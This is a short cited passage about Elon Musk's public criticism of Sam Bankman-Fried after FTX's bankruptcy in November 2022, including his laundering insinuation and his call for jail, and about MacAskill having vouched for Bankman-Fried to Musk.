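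Musk, whose gift to FLI was one of Tiku's examples, spent the rest of the year attacking Bankman-Fried. He and the investor Mark Cuban sharply criticised Bankman-Fried the day after the bankruptcy (Mollman, 2022). By 15 November Musk was asking whether FTX had secretly laundered money for the Democratic Party, a suggestion that Hetzner (2022) called a conspiracy theory. On 3 December he called for Bankman-Fried to go to jail (Fortune, 2022). He does not seem to have taken back his praise for MacAskill's book, although MacAskill had vouched for Bankman-Fried to him in March.
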